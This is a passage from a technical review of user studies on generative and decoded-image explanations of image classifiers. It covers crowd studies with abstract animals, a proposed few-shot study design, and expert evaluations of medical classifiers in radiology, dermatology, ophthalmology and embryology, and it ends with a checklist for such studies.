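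The counterfactual images had no significant overall advantage over the grid ($p=0.441$). They helped people recognise the legs' position and the animal's colour, but led more people to consider the background relevant. The colour result is the most encouraging for decoders, because colour was the planted cue that the classifier relied on most and that people often missed in the grid. But this result is tentative because the researchers had not planned the tests of individual attributes before collecting data. After correction for eight tests, the p-values for colour and background were both 0.033.

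The result also doesn't prove that the two explanations are equally good. The counterfactual group scored 3.7 points higher, and the study may have been too small to confirm a modest advantage. The researchers also removed 18 of the 80 people who saw counterfactuals but only 9 of the 80 who saw the grid. If counterfactuals caused more of the serious misunderstandings, removing those people made counterfactuals look better.

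Participants did much worse with concepts than they would have by guessing. Most thought the background was relevant and the legs weren't, so the explanation misled them. Many expected the highlighting to cover only the relevant part, such as the legs, but it often covered the whole animal. Colour and shape also occupy the same pixels, so highlighting a region can't show which of the two matters.

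### Small changes that looked important

The background errors matter for any method that renders directions as images. To find the cause, Sixt and colleagues trained another network to measure the attributes in each counterfactual image. On average, the legs' position changed by 0.662 over a row, the animal's colour by 0.440 and the background by only 0.045. Twenty-nine participants reported seeing no background change. Another 21 noticed one; 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant, and 9 that the change was too small to matter.

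The decoder was the exact inverse of the encoder, so it did not introduce these changes. They were part of the shortest path to a different score in the embedding space. This can happen when a classifier's weights use one coordinate to correct for another, as in the earlier example where moving along the weights also changed the brightness. A faithful picture can therefore still mislead people about which attributes matter.

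The participants' answers were also somewhat reasonable. Changing the background typically shifted the classifier's score by 0.523, nearly as much as changing the block shape did (0.577). The researchers counted background as irrelevant because its effect had no consistent direction. But "relevant" can also mean that an attribute sometimes affects the output, and the background fits that definition. Researchers should choose a definition and explain it to participants before asking them for a yes-or-no answer.

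The written answers showed that many people expected a relevant attribute to agree with the class in every image. When they saw a blue Stretchy, they concluded that colour couldn't matter, and most who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. Others understood that a cue can make one answer more likely without deciding it. Instructions should therefore include an example of a cue that is useful but sometimes wrong.

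### Other tests with people

Participants in StylEx's user study could usually recognise what changed in the generated images. This is a useful minimum, since an image can't help anyone who doesn't see the change. But Sixt and colleagues criticise earlier studies for using only such tasks. Someone can recognise that a series of faces starts to smile without learning whether the classifier relies on the smile, the cheeks or something correlated with both.

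*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than Feature Visualizations* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared natural images that strongly activate an individual network unit with images synthesised to do so. Sixt and colleagues report that the natural images could be more helpful for understanding the network's activations. Reading a prototype or a latent direction is a different task, but the result is another reason to compare decoded images with real ones rather than with no explanation.

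*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) generates images and written reports about a classifier without using its training data. It searches for words that make Stable Diffusion produce images the classifier assigns strongly to a class. One language model then describes the images, and another writes a report on possible biases. DEXTER visualises classes and individual units, whereas a decoder can render any chosen embedding.

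One hundred crowd workers took part in a test of DEXTER. In one part, each person saw 15 generated images next to real photographs with a heat map marking the region that activated a unit, and chose what the generated image and the marked region had in common, such as colour, texture or meaning. DEXTER's images more often matched in meaning or context, while images from DiffExplainer, an earlier method, more often matched in appearance. People chose "none" less often for DEXTER. The difference between the two methods was significant ($p=0.032$), but the task did not test whether people could predict or explain the classifier's behaviour, only whether they saw similarities.

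In the other part, people rated four reports about classifiers that distinguish 20–29-year-olds from 50–59-year-olds. Two reports were about a classifier trained on data in which men were over-represented in the younger group and women in the older one, and two were about a classifier trained on balanced data. The average rating was 4.0 out of 5. However, participants read in the question whether the classifier was biased and then rated how well the report identified this, so the study doesn't show that people could discover the bias from the report.

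The report on the biased classifier's younger group lists skin tone and facial features as possible biases before it mentions a "slight focus" on men. A reader who already knows about the gender bias can find it in the text, but another reader might conclude that skin tone is the main problem. A stronger test would ask people who haven't been told the bias to name it after reading the report. It would also include reports about the wrong classifier, to check whether people rate accurate reports higher.

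Carnemolla and colleagues also had a language model rate the reports, and they describe its ratings as statistically equivalent to people's. The averages were 4.5 and 4.0, a difference just inside their limit of half a point. For one of the reports on the unbiased classifier, the ratings were 4.8 and 3.9. A language model may help in preparing a study, but the gap is too large for it to replace participants. Low pay may have affected the human ratings, since workers received $0.50 for a task that took about ten minutes on average.

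Some recent work includes no test with people. Baia and Cavallaro (2025), in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, explain why a classifier considers a photograph private by removing concepts such as "woman" or "driver" from its embedding. They present the decisive concepts as words, so they need no decoder. On one dataset, removing concepts changed the classifier's answer for 99.4% of the private images it had classified correctly. This figure measures the effect on the classifier, but people might still misunderstand the words or draw the wrong conclusion from them. A study of decoders could include this kind of text explanation as an alternative to pictures.

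None of these studies tests a metric-learning or few-shot encoder. Ross and colleagues studied generative models and left the evaluation of embeddings to future work. The classifiers in the other studies have fixed classes, while a few-shot classifier gets new prototypes with every task. Its users already have the support images and may learn as much from them as from a decoded prototype.

### A study for few-shot encoders

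The missing study should test whether people learn something from decoded images that they don't learn from the support images and the classifier's outputs. The following design, which nobody has tried yet, adapts the abstract animals of Sixt and colleagues.

An experimenter could train eight prototypical networks on many small tasks with two classes each. For four networks, the classes in the training tasks would differ in animal colour, while block shape would vary at random within each class. For the other four, the classes would differ in block shape, while colour would vary at random. All eight networks would then get the same test task, with five support images per class. The support images of class A would all show blue animals made of cubes, and those of class B would all show red animals made of spheres, so the support images alone couldn't reveal whether a network relies on colour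 or shape.

Before recruiting anyone, researchers should check that each network relies on the intended cue. They should test it on animals with conflicting cues, such as a blue animal made of spheres, and keep it only if it follows the intended cue at least 95% of the time. They should then freeze the networks, fit a decoder to each and apply the re-encoding check. They should also use another network to measure whether the intended cue changes more than the other one between the decoded prototypes. If it doesn't, the decoder has failed, and a study with people would add little.

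Assign participants at random to one of three groups. Everyone sees the support images, plus 50 further images for each network:

| Group | Images shown for each network |
|---|---|
| Grid | 50 query images, sorted by the log-odds of A over B |
| Decoder | 25 sorted query images and 25 decoded images that move from one prototype towards the other |
| Control | 25 sorted query images and 25 decoded images made in the same way from an untrained encoder |

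The grid is the baseline. Colour and shape should agree in about 90% of the query images, so the grid contains about five exceptions. A careful viewer can find the answer from these, which makes the grid a demanding baseline. The control group shows whether any benefit comes from what the trained encoder learned. Researchers should tell its members about the untrained encoder after the study.

Each participant studies four networks, two of each kind, in random order. For each network, the participant sees five new animals with conflicting cues and predicts whether the network will choose A or B. Random guessing gives an expected accuracy of 50%, and knowing the true class can't help because the support images don't determine which cue defines it. The main result is the share of correct predictions. Participants also rate their confidence and name the cue they think the network uses. The instructions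 should explain that a useful cue can sometimes be wrong.

A small pilot should come first. If the grid group already scores above about 85%, there is little room for improvement, and the query images should contain fewer exceptions.

The sample size depends on the smallest benefit worth detecting. Ten percentage points seems reasonable, because a smaller gain might not justify training and checking a decoder. Participants will usually either work out a network's cue or not, so their five answers about it will tend to be right or wrong together. Someone with a 70% chance of working out each of four networks would have a score with a standard deviation of about 23 points. With 25 points to allow for differences between people, a 90% chance of detecting a ten-point benefit requires

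$$n=2\,(1.96+1.28)^2\left(\frac{25}{10}\right)^2\approx132$$

people per group. Sixt and colleagues removed 20% of their completed responses, so it would be sensible to recruit 165 per group, or 495 in total. They estimated that repeating their two studies, with 290 people, would cost about £2,500. At the same cost per person, this study would cost roughly £4,300. The calculation treats the eight networks as equally easy to understand. The analysis should allow for differences between them, and large differences would call for more networks as well as more people.

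The researchers should publish the analysis plan and the rules for excluding participants before collecting data. They should also repeat the analysis with everyone they assigned to a group, to see whether the exclusions affect the result.

With 132 people per group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 6 points on either side of the measured difference. The table gives three possible outcomes for the decoder group compared with the grid group.

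| Difference in accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 6 to 18 | The decoded images help, if the control group does not improve as much |
| 5 points | −1 to 11 | Undecided |
| 2 points | −4 to 8 | The decoder does not provide a ten-point benefit |

The last outcome would count against the decoder, because people would learn about as much from the same number of ordinary images. An equal gain in the control group would also count against it, since that group's decoded images contain nothing the trained encoder learned. The worst outcome would be higher confidence without higher accuracy, because the pictures would then make people trust wrong conclusions more.

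## Testing decoders with medical and scientific experts

Specialists might learn more from decoded images than lay participants do. A crowd worker can see that the heart grows in a series of X-rays, but a radiologist also knows that an enlarged heart is a sign of disease and that a darker film usually isn't. Several research groups have asked specialists to work out from generated images what a medical classifier relies on.

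### Confidence in chest X-ray predictions

Cohen and colleagues tested their latent-shift videos on two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience. The radiologists judged 240 chest X-rays for which a classifier had predicted one of six conditions, such as an enlarged heart or a mass. Half of these predictions were false positives, meaning the condition was absent according to the dataset's label.

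The radiologists assessed every X-ray twice, once with three traditional heat maps and once with a looping video of the decoded images and a heat map computed from them. Each time, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in the prediction and whether the model was using the correct feature.

With the video, average confidence in correct predictions was 0.15 points higher than with the traditional heat maps ($p=0.01$). Confidence in false positives was 0.04 points higher ($p=0.57$). Cohen and colleagues had expected lower confidence in false positives, and they worry that predictions from a model make readers overconfident. They add that some of the dataset's labels may have been wrong.

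An explanation that helps radiologists judge a model should raise their confidence in correct predictions more than in false ones. In this study, the gap between the two widened by 0.11 points. Two radiologists each rated 120 images of each kind, giving 240 ratings per kind, and the published standard deviations are 0.95 and 1.06. The 0.11-point change therefore has a standard error of about 0.09 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.29. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because this calculation treats all the ratings as independent. Although the change in confidence was significant for one kind of prediction and not the other, the study doesn't show that the videos helped the radiologists tell right predictions from wrong ones.

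*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) is an extended abstract about the same experiment. It adds results for the two conditions that benefited most. The table shows how confidence changed with the video.

| Condition | Correct predictions | False positives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | +0.15 | +0.04 | 0.11 |
| Mass | +0.25 | −0.15 | 0.40 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | +0.23 | −0.03 | 0.26 |
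| Average of the other four | about +0.1 | about +0.1 | about 0 |

The last row can be calculated from the others because each condition had 20 correct and 20 false predictions. For these four conditions, the videos raised confidence in correct and false predictions by about the same amount.

The classifier sometimes labeled a port (a small device implanted under the skin for giving drugs) as a mass. The port shrank in the video, so the radiologist could see the mistake. This may explain the result for masses, but a single condition has only 40 ratings of each kind. Even if the videos had no effect on the gap, at least one of six conditions would show a gap this large about one time in five.

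The radiologists' comments may be more useful than their ratings. One suspected that the classifier sometimes predicted a pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung, just because the X-ray showed a chest tube. Doctors insert these tubes to treat the condition, and a tube can still be there after the air has gone. The heat maps fit this suspicion. For pneumothorax, their overlap with the areas experts had marked was at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the classifier separated the cases fairly well (AUC 0.78). Another possible cause, which Cohen and colleagues suggest, is that images of 224 × 224 pixels are too coarse to show small features at the edge of the lung. Comparing the classifier's predictions for patients without pneumothorax, some with a tube and some without, would help decide between the two explanations.

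The videos do depend on the classifier. When Cohen and colleagues randomized its weights layer by layer, the heat maps from latent shift changed faster than traditional heat maps did. An explanation can therefore be sensitive to the model without helping people catch its mistakes.

The design also limits what we can conclude. The radiologists always saw some explanation, so we don't know how they would have done with the prediction alone. They saw the video and its heat map together, so either could have caused the change. They rated their confidence but never had to accept or reject a prediction. One reader's initials match those of a co-author, so the readers may not have been independent of the project. Because the autoencoder tends to lower predictions, some videos may have started from an image the classifier no longer labelled positive.

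### Dermatologists and five skin-lesion classifiers

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) had specialists describe classifiers instead of rating single predictions. The team examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two came from smartphone apps, two from academic research, and one was a smaller version of a competition winner. A peer-reviewed version appeared in December 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.

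They trained ten GANs, one for each combination of classifier and image collection. One collection contained ordinary clinical photographs and the other dermoscopic images, taken through a magnifying instrument. Each generator takes an image and a desired prediction and produces a changed image, rather than decoding a point in the classifier's embedding space. Training rewards images that look real, produce the desired prediction and can be changed back into the original.

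An earlier version of the method compared each generated image with real images that had received the same prediction. This could lead the generator to make changes that often accompany a prediction without affecting it. For example, if malignant lesions appear more often on older skin, the generator might add wrinkles that the classifier ignores. DeGrave and colleagues instead compared the generated images with all real images, to avoid favoring such changes.

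For each original photograph, the generator produced a "benign" version and a "malignant" version. Two board-certified dermatologists, each with six years of experience, compared them as follows:

1. They removed pairs with visible artefacts. The researchers also removed pairs in which the two versions didn't fall on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold.
2. They viewed the remaining pairs independently, in random order, without knowing which version was which or which classifier was involved.
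3. They chose the version that looked more likely to be a melanoma.
4. They recorded every feature that differed, and in which direction. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words, and the researchers turned these descriptions into a list for the rest. The dermatologists could still add new terms.

The analysis used 192 original photographs for all five classifiers, which makes 960 pairs. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so each dermatologist spent roughly 24 hours on the task.

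The dermatologists noted darker pigmentation of the lesion in most pairs, more often than any other difference. It usually shifted a classifier's output towards malignant, which matches how dermatologists read a dark lesion. The exception was ModelDerm, an academic classifier, on dermoscopic images, which were absent from its training data. Some classifiers also responded to irregular pigment networks, the number of colours or a blue-white veil, all of which dermatologists use too.

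Features outside the lesion, including hair, brown spots and the texture of the surrounding skin, also affected some classifiers, sometimes in opposite directions. In clinical photographs, darker surrounding skin was the second most frequent difference and always went with a malignant prediction. The classifiers may treat dark skin as a sign of cancer, but DeGrave and colleagues point out that the generators may not separate skin tone from lighting, so we can't tell from the pictures which of the two affected the predictions.

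### Agreement and a test on real photographs

DeGrave and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. With two equally likely answers, agreeing on 80% of pairs gives a kappa of 0.6. They calculated it between each dermatologist and each classifier, for the question of which version looked more malignant. Agreement was generally better than chance, but kappa was negative for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images. Scanoma, one of the smartphone apps, agreed best with the dermatologists on both collections, although other classifiers were more accurate. A classifier can therefore respond to the features an expert expects and still be a poor classifier.

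These values don't show whether the two dermatologists agreed about the features. Each feature's frequency is averaged over both of them, so a feature that one noted in every pair and the other never noted would have a frequency of 50%.

The study went further than most by testing a finding without the generator. The dermatologists noticed that surrounding skin often became pinker in the generated images. The researchers interpreted this as a change in lighting or colour balance and used a standard colour formula to shift the tint of all 20,260 real dermoscopic images. DeepDerm, the other academic classifier, gave pinker images more benign predictions, while Scanoma gave them more malignant ones, matching the pattern in the generated images. The largest change in any classifier's output was a drop of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a different lamp or camera could affect a diagnosis.

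This is strong evidence for one feature. DeGrave and colleagues did not run such a test for hair, skin texture or brown spots, because they knew of no reliable way to change most features one at a time. They found that a retrained generator changed the same features, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance in training the generator, although retrained generators can still share the same bias.

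The screening may also have made the classifiers look more sensible than they are. The analysis included only 92 of the 889 clinical photographs, partly because a photograph had to produce clean pictures for all five classifiers. If a classifier relied on something that the generator could draw only as a strange artefact, the dermatologists would have removed the pictures that showed it.

### A panel for eight prediction tasks

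In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues applied StylEx to eight tasks, including some that classifiers can perform but no doctor can by eye, such as predicting from a photograph of the retina whether a person smokes. StylEx changes one style coordinate at a time, whereas DeGrave and colleagues' generators could change several features at once.

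A panel of machine-learning engineers, social scientists and doctors discussed the images. A single ophthalmologist gave the initial interpretation of both kinds of eye photograph, and a single radiologist did the same for the chest X-rays. The panel worked towards a consensus, so it is unclear how far its members would have agreed independently.

The table gives some of the features and the panel's interpretations.

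| Image | Change in the generated image | Prediction it favours | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | Wider veins | Smoker | Known association |
| Retina | Narrower small arteries | High blood pressure | Known association |
| Front of the eye | Spokes in the lens | Cataract | Known sign |
| Front of the eye | Thicker eyeliner | Low haemoglobin | Misleading cue linked to sex |
| Front of the eye | Paler eyelid margin | Poor blood-sugar control | Possibly a subtle sign of gland disease |
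| Chest X-ray | Larger left side of the heart | Abnormal | Known sign |
| Chest X-ray | Darker image | Abnormal | Possibly portable machines, often used for sicker patients |

The known signs test the method. If the images for a cataract classifier had shown no cataracts, nobody should have trusted the less familiar results. The panel needed more than medical knowledge to interpret the eyeliner. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and eyeliner also raised the predicted probability that the person was female. This supports the panel's interpretation, but the prediction of sex came from the classifier and the images came from the same generator. Photographing the same people with and without eyeliner would be an independent test.

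Lang and colleagues present the new associations as hypotheses and say that their method can't establish causes. They also found features that experts could see changing but couldn't describe or explain. These deserve as much attention as the familiar ones, because a doctor checking a classifier might overlook a feature that has no name. Even visible features can be hard to name consistently. Lang and colleagues call the X-ray feature underexposure in their abstract but overexposure in their results section.

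Some features affected the prediction in the opposite direction from what the panel expected. A pale ring around the cornea becomes more common with age, and so does high blood sugar, so the panel expected a thicker ring to favour a prediction of poor blood-sugar control. In the generated images, a thicker ring favoured the opposite prediction. The panel suggested that the screening programme that supplied the photographs refers its sickest patients elsewhere, which leaves healthier older people in the data. This may well be true, but if the result had matched their expectation, the panel could have explained it just as easily by age. When experts could have explained either result, their explanation is weak evidence for the feature, so they should write down the direction they expect before they see the images.

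### Embryos and the missing cell mass

Fertility clinics grade embryos by their appearance to help choose which to transfer. *Visual interpretability of image-based classification models by generative latent space disentanglement* (Rotem, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) introduces DISCOVER, a generative model designed to reveal the visual properties that drive an embryo classifier's decisions. Its latent space is disentangled, so an embryologist can watch one property change at a time and try to name it. The model can show which properties matter to the classifier overall and which matter for a single embryo.

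The embryo labels were explicitly based in part on the inner cell mass, the group of cells that develops into the fetus, which allows a check that most medical studies lack. None of DISCOVER's latent features showed the inner cell mass influencing the classifier. Several other features might together contain the same information, or the classifier might not use it. Someone relying on the decoded images alone would probably conclude that the classifier ignores the inner cell mass. Blurring that region in real embryo images and measuring the change in the classifier's output would show whether it does.

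Embryologists trained in one laboratory may give a feature the same name because they share a convention. According to Americans for BGU, which supports Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, the images came from the company AIVF, whose own embryologists examined the embryos. *Investigating discrepancies in accuracy, agreement and interpretability for single-frame embryo classification tasks* notes that embryo grading varies between clinics, protocols and individuals, so embryologists from several clinics would provide a stronger test.

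A later review, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Assisted Reproductive Technology* (Kritsotaki, Diamantidis and colleagues, 2026), covers studies published up to the end of 2025. Most still used past data from a single centre, and few assessed a system prospectively or measured its effect on decisions. The review also warns that people often interpret explanations as biological causes, although the data are only observational.

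### When experts choose the explanations

Experts can distort an explanation if they decide in advance which features it may contain. In *Concept-based reasoning in medical imaging*, Vats, Pedersen and Mohammed (2023) trained a GAN on 200,000 images from cameras that patients swallow to film the gut, and extracted 512 directions from its latent space. A gastroenterologist with 28 years of experience then looked at images generated for each direction and helped to name those related to disease. These directions represented mild and severe inflammation, changes in blood vessels, ulcers and polyps.

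When a classifier labels an image abnormal, an encoder maps the image into the GAN's latent space, and the system returns the nearest of these named directions as the explanation. The system doesn't use the classifier to train the encoder or choose the direction. It would therefore give the same explanation for two classifiers that labelled the same image abnormal, even if one had responded to an ulcer and the other to a smear on the lens.

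The list also leaves out debris, intestinal fluid and the type of camera, because these aren't signs of disease. If a classifier relied on debris, the system would still name a disease, which would make sense to a doctor but hide the fault that an inspection should find. Vats and colleagues don't report an agreement measure or a test with readers, so nothing in the study would reveal such a case.

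The same problem can arise less visibly when experts look at decoded images. In Sixt and colleagues' study of abstract animals, lay people often thought a slight change in the background mattered. A dermatologist who sees a lesion darken and the background turn slightly pink has a good medical reason to focus on the lesion. This avoids the lay participants' mistake if the classifier ignores the background, but if the classifier uses the background, the dermatologist overlooks something that matters. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that how often a feature appears in their results depends partly on how readily the dermatologists notice it.

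Experts also can't reliably recognise generated images. In *Evaluating diagnostic content of AI-generated chest radiography*, five radiologists with at least five years of experience tried to tell real X-rays from images made by a GAN. They were right 66.2% of the time, but two of the five did no better than chance. On the generated images alone, the group as a whole did no better than chance. A doctor may therefore be unable to see that the generator has added or left out a detail.

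*When expertise fails*, a study of generated images of the skin condition vitiligo, cites a review that found no standard benchmarks for telling biologically valid images from merely plausible ones. An image used to inspect a classifier has to be biologically valid and also has to show the change that affected the classifier's output.

### A checklist for expert studies

The following steps address the weaknesses of these studies. They assume that the decoder has already passed the technical checks, such as re-encoding.

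1. **Include wrong predictions.** Use false negatives as well as false positives, since the radiologists saw only positive predictions. Confirm the true answers with biopsies, follow-up or several independent experts, so that errors in the labels don't count as errors by the readers.
2. **Blind the readers.** They shouldn't know whether a prediction is correct, which classifier made it or which generated version is meant to look diseased. They also shouldn't have helped to build the system.
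3. **Record expectations first.** Before seeing any decoded images, each reader should give a diagnosis and list the features that ought to matter, with the expected direction of each.
4. **Compare several conditions.** Show some readers the prediction alone, some a heat map and some the decoded images. A control group should see images decoded for a classifier with random weights.
5. **Ask for decisions as well as confidence.** Readers should accept or reject each prediction, and the researchers should report the results for correct and wrong predictions separately.
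6. **Have readers name features independently.** Report how often they agree with one another before any discussion. Keep the features that nobody can name, and count the images removed because of artefacts.
7. **Recruit enough readers.** Detecting a gap of 0.11 points with 80% probability would take about five and a half times as many ratings as Cohen and colleagues collected. Additional readers are more useful than additional images from the same two people, because the result should apply to other doctors.
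8. **Confirm the named features on real images.** Change one feature at a time where possible, as DeGrave and colleagues did with colour. Otherwise, compare real cases that differ in that feature but are similar in age, sex, disease and equipment.

Pictures can increase readers' trust in a classifier without improving their decisions. Suppose half of the predictions are correct, and without pictures readers accept 80% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones, so they make the right decision in 65% of cases. With pictures, they accept 90% of the correct predictions and 60% of the wrong ones. They are still right in only 65% of cases, and they now accept more of the classifier's mistakes.
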